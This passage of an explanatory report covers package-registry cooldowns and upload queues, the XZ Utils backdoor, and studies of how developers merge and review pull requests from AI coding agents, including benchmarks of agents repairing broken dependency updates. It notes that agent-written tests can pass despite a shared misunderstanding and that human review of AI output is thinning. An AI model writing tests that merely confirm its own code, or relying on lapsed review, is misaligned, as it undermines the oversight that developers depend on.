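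In carlana's forum thread about the essay, Woodruff agreed that waiting is free-riding, but said that developers benefit from the work of security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly. These companies scan packages as soon as they appear, so they can detect malware without anyone being infected first. Woodruff cited the 2026 attacks on the security scanner Trivy and the Python package LiteLLM, which scanning companies detected.

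The two attacks described above mostly support Woodruff. Aikido found the malicious code in chalk and debug through scanning. StepSecurity, another security company, says it detected the axios attack through its monitoring and reported both versions to npm. But users were also filing reports about axios at around the same time, so scanners may not have been the only reason for the quick response. If everyone used a cooldown, some of those early user reports would be lost, but the scanners would still run.

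The free-rider essay proposes that registries hold back new releases themselves. With this system, called an upload queue, npm would wait several days before making an uploaded version public. In the meantime, scanners and volunteers could examine it, and npm could notify all of the package's maintainers, giving any who had not made the release a chance to stop it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

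An upload queue would protect people who install packages by hand, without any configuration. But it would depend on scanners and volunteers to catch malicious releases at least as much as a universal cooldown does, because ordinary users would no longer run the release during the wait. The registry would also need a way to let urgent fixes through and people to review them. The essay suggests charging companies for faster reviews to help pay for this.

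### Malware that outlasts the wait

Attackers could respond to cooldowns by making their code harder to notice. insanitybit argues that past attacks can't show how well cooldowns would work if everyone used them, because those attackers expected their targets to update quickly. Datadog warns that patient attackers may delay the malware's first action until the waiting period is over. A scanner that reads the code can still find the malware before it runs, but only if the scanner recognises the code as malicious.

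A careful attack can stay hidden for longer than developers wait to update. In 2024, an attacker who had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools for Linux, added a backdoor that could give outsiders control of some computers. According to insanitybit, it took five weeks to discover. A wait of three days, seven days or even Snyk's 21 would have been too short. According to the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a Debian user found the backdoor after noticing slow remote logins. If fewer people had installed the release during those weeks, it might have been discovered even later.

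GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. It recommends several other precautions, including reviewing updates before merging them, which few developers seem to do thoroughly. Turning off installation scripts in CI and limiting the permissions of CI access keys may be more realistic. insanitybit would go further and have package managers run installations in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the internet. These limits reduce the damage from a malicious release even before anyone identifies it, but they would not have stopped the debug malware, which ran in users' browsers.

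## Do the findings carry over to pull requests written by AI agents?

AI coding agents use language models to write code changes and open pull requests themselves. Some findings about dependency bots carry over, since people also merge many of the agents' pull requests quickly and without commenting. The main difference is the evidence developers have. They can accept a dependency update without reading it partly because many other projects run the same code, but an agent usually writes code that only one project will ever run.

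### Version changes and new code

Suppose Vera asks an agent to rewrite her library's error handling. No other project has tested the new code, so it can't have a compatibility score. A cooldown wouldn't help either, because nobody else will install the change and find faults during the wait. She can judge the change only by her own tests, the agent's description and the code.

A developer reviewing an agent's pull request can at least see every line of code it would add, which isn't possible with most dependency updates. But reading those lines takes much longer than glancing at a version number.

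The closest comparison of bots, agents and people is *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), which covers 349,156 GitHub pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them changed infrastructure code, the text files that tools such as Terraform use to set up servers, networks and access permissions. The study classes an agent's request as "disclosed" if it came from the agent's own account or carried the agent's signature, and as "silent" if it came from another account, usually a developer's, but its commits contained traces such as "Generated with Claude Code".

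| | Bots | Disclosed agents | Silent agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 111,192 | 10,779 | 27,842 | 199,343 |
| Median lines changed | 26 | 247 | 302 | 71 |
| Median files changed | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Share that upgraded a version | 88.2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Merged | 51.8% | 76.3% | 87.4% | 78.9% |
| Merge rate relative to people's in the same repositories | −29.9 points | −10.4 points | −4.0 points | – |

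A typical agent request was about ten times as long as a typical bot request. The bots' low merge rate again comes mostly from superseded requests, which made up about 70% of the bot requests closed without merging, compared with 13% for people. Excluding superseded requests would raise the bots' merge rate from 52% to about 78%, and people's from 79% to 81%. These adjusted rates are rough because the researchers worked out the reasons for closing from a smaller sample.

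Pull requests from silent agents had the highest merge rate, but developers tend to use these agents in repositories that merge a higher share of pull requests in general. Repositories with silent-agent requests merged 86% of people's requests, compared with 76% in other repositories. Within the same repositories, silent-agent requests had a slightly lower merge rate than people's.

The merge rate can also depend on which account opens the request. Copilot's work had a merge rate of 86.6% when a developer submitted the commits, but 70.3% when Copilot opened the request. A developer who submits the work has probably decided it is worth merging and, unlike Wyrich and colleagues' bot, can remind colleagues to review it. However, Claude's two rates were almost the same, at 88.3% and 89.8%.

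### How often people accept agents' work

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They searched GitHub for signs of five agents, such as account names, branch names and lines naming Claude as co-author, and found 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an enlarged version with 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025. Most later studies use the 33,596 of these that come from repositories with more than 100 stars.

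The table combines results from the first version with merge rates that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) calculated from the larger sample.

| Author of the request | Merged, over 500 stars, to June 2025 | Median hours to merge | Merged, over 100 stars, to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 | 59.0% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 | 65.2% |
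| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 | 43.0% |
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 | – |

As with dependency bots, open requests account for part of the gap in merge rates between agents and people. In the June data, about 30% of Copilot's requests were still open, compared with 7% of people's. Excluding open requests raises the merge rate to 54% for Copilot, 75% for Codex and 83% for people.

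The overall merge rate in the larger sample is 71.5%, but Codex opened 65% of the requests, and without its requests the rate is 51%. The newest requests date from August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how often developers accept agents' work today.

Half of Codex's merged requests took 18 minutes or less. Li and colleagues saw this as a sign of efficiency but questioned how thorough the reviews were. Those 18 minutes may not include all the checking, because a developer may have read the change before the pull request existed. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't separate requests an agent opened on its own from those a person started.

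Merge rates varied widely by type of task. Across all agents, developers merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of CI changes, but only 27% of Copilot's attempts to make software faster. A mistake in documentation can't break the program, so developers may accept such changes more easily, just as many would let a bot merge a patch update.

### Agents and dependency changes

Developers still left most routine dependency work to bots in the first half of 2025. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (*Who Said CVE?*, 2026) searched the repositories in the 33,596-request sample for the standard identifiers of known vulnerabilities. Bots posted them in 4,184 pull requests, people in 1,247 and agents in 34. Most of the bot mentions came from Dependabot and Renovate. The search missed fixes that didn't name the vulnerability, but the difference is too large to be explained mainly by those missed fixes.

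It is unclear how readily developers accept agents' dependency updates. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) lists dependency management among the tasks where agents consistently have high merge rates. But Barrak and colleagues found that agents' upgrades were about 12 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's upgrades in the same repositories. Both findings can be true if developers accept agents' upgrades more often than agents' other work but less often than people's upgrades.

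The 12-point gap may not reflect distrust. Barrak and colleagues read ten silent-agent upgrades that were closed without being merged. Automation had closed four for inactivity, and newer updates had replaced three.

Agents also choose package versions while doing other work. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from agents and people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. Agents' changes removed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people's removed 1,975 and introduced 659.

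The human figures may include work by bots. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked the AIDev pull requests labelled as human for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and removed 1,044 that bots or agents had written, leaving 5,574. Singla and colleagues used the uncleaned set of 6,618. If Dependabot wrote some of the mislabelled requests, its security updates could account for part of people's better record. The comparison also doesn't match people and agents by task, so people may have been asked to fix vulnerabilities more often.

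Adding a new package is a bigger decision than updating an existing one, because the project then depends on another group of developers. Agents seem to do this rarely. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent requests added a new dependency. The agent specified a version in 75% of those cases.

### Who reviews agents' requests

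Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. The missing reviews don't necessarily mean neglect, because many people's requests have no recorded review either. In repositories where the researchers could compare the two, 29% of agents' requests and 35% of people's had no recorded review.

Many of the recorded reviews came from other AI systems. When only human reviews are counted, the rates become almost identical, with at least one person reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. People seem to give agents' pull requests more attention than those from bots, which rarely got human comments in Wyrich and colleagues' data, although the two studies counted different things.

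The comments differed in content, however. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary review is also broad, and includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism. The number of comments therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

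Pull requests from heavy users of agents may get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. But only about 50% of these people's work was reviewed in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests appeared in the data.

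*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked with AI, contributors who owned little or none of a project's code got their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because reviewers would normally have more reason to check a newcomer's work. But the newcomers may have chosen easier tasks, which would also explain the quick approvals.

### A company that doubled its output

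*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. This study is separate from the Dependabot research by Runzhi He and colleagues. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

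| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Requests with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests that a person approved without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. If the review rates in the table apply to the same period, the number of requests without any human review rose about ninefold, because both the total and the unreviewed share increased.

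The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, and the extra requests got a quick approval or no approval. Similarly, developers in the busiest projects that Mohayeji and colleagues studied kept merging the bot's requests but did less of the extra work by hand.

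Human review became less common across the company, whether or not AI had written the code. The decline wasn't because reviewers were careless with AI-written code in particular. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the others, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

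The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the next week or two than a new feature. The researchers took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is weaker evidence against a gradual one. Reversals per developer still rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while the number of requests rose to 1.8 times. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to a particular change, which is harder when fewer people have read the code. The researchers had no data on production failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

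AI may not have caused the whole increase in output. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at the same time, which could include better AI models. The company also had many new repositories and no limits on AI spending, so most companies would probably see a smaller effect.

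### Adaptation or a formality

One interpretation of these results is that people, unable to read everything, sensibly let tests and automated reviewers check routine changes and save their attention for the difficult ones. Many developers already treat dependency updates this way, and they rarely reverse the security updates they merge. Late in the study, the company formally adopted such a system, sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The company's reversal rate stayed stable, which suggests that the reviews it gave up had not been catching many serious faults.

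Another interpretation is that approval has become a formality, so a recorded approval is weaker evidence that a person understood the change. This wouldn't show in the merge rate, which stays high if reviewers approve everything. Later repairs may be more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that changes to agent-written code more often correct mistakes. The agents' code may have more faults, or people may just have less reason to change it for other purposes.

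A silent approval fits either interpretation, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. To tell them apart, researchers could plant faults in agent-written pull requests, with the company's permission, and count how many the reviewers catch. Hejderup and Gousios used planted faults to measure how well tests check dependencies, but none of the studies discussed here has used them to test people reviewing agents' code.

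Tests are also a less reliable check on agents' pull requests than on dependency bots'. A project's tests usually exist before a dependency update arrives, so they check it independently. An agent can write the tests along with the code, so both could reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, and the tests would still pass.

### Agents that repair broken updates

When a dependency update breaks a project, a bot and an agent can work on the same pull request. The bot changes the version number, and the agent edits the project's code to work with the new release. Bots leave these edits to people, so it matters whether agents can make them reliably.

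Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built a test of this ability called DepBench. They started with 4,660 merged bot requests where people had also changed source code or tests. They separated each request into the version change, the developer's repair and the changes to the tests, then checked four versions of the project:

- **Original project:** the checks had to pass.
- **New dependency and new tests, without the repair:** the checks had to fail.
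- **New dependency, new tests and the repair:** the checks had to pass.
- **New tests and the repair, without the new dependency:** the checks had to fail.

These conditions ensure that the update caused the failure and that the repair fixed it. Only 203 requests met them. In one, Dependabot had updated the glob package in a project called js-wacz from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The new version no longer supported the `glob.sync` function as the project used it, so a developer had to switch the code and tests to `globSync`.

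Agents received the project as it was before the update and had an hour to install the new version of the package and repair the code. They could read the package's documentation, but not the developer's repair or the new tests. The best of ten combinations of model and software was GPT-5.5 in Copilot's command-line tool, which solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). The same model solved only 70 tasks in Claude Code, so the surrounding software made a large difference. Stronger models have come out since and would probably solve more.

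Agents often fixed only some of the affected files. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote instructions telling agents to read the migration guide, update the affected code throughout the project and test the result. With these instructions, the best combination solved about 115 tasks, 15% more than without them, and the runner-up solved about 105, an increase of 6%.

*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, 89.5% with GPT-5.5, on a different benchmark that is also called DepBench. This benchmark has 95 major updates to ten popular libraries, such as the move from version 4 to version 5 of JUnit, a tool for testing Java programs. The system first condenses the release notes into a short list of rules for changing the code. It then finds the places in the project that the rules affect and prompts a language model for a repair in a single step.

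The 89.5% and 49.3% aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues chose libraries with well-documented changes and gave their system around ten source files in each case. Luo and colleagues' agents had to search the whole project, and missing files were a common reason for failure. An ordinary project may be closer to Luo and colleagues' harder test, because many packages have poor documentation.

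Release notes helped only after the system had condensed them. Providing the full notes lowered models' success rates by up to 10.5 percentage points and agents' by up to 23.2. The full notes mixed useful instructions with details of internal changes, and models given them often produced no repair.

Most updates need no repair, so running an agent on every one would waste money and computing time. In *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, Fan, Yin and Chen (2026) built a simple model to choose which updates to send to an agent. It used only the pull request's title, whether a bot had opened it and whether it was marked as a dependency update. Of the 497 requests they tested it on, 72 had needed a repair, and 37 of those were in the 20% that the model ranked as riskiest.

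Choosing requests this way raised the share that needed repair to one in 2.7, from one in 6.9 when sending them all to an agent. But it missed almost half of the repairs. The researchers had also searched for requests containing words such as "fix", so repairs are probably rarer in a normal queue and the model would raise more false alarms there. They stress that a low-risk ranking means only that a project can skip the repair agent, not that it can merge the update automatically.

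Developers may not know that their project needs a repair. Luo and colleagues describe a case from September 2026 in which the music-streaming company Spotify automatically installed a dependency update that passed the company's safety checks but failed after release and affected users. A system that calls a repair agent only after a failed test would not have called one in this case.

A successful repair also changes what the developer has to review. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the developers' own repairs changed a median of ten files. If an agent makes the repair, a pull request that began as a version change also contains code written for one project. Other projects' test results can still help the developer judge the new dependency version, but not the agent's changes. The agent may also have had to edit the tests, as the developer did in js-wacz, so a passing result is weaker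 evidence than it was for the version change alone.
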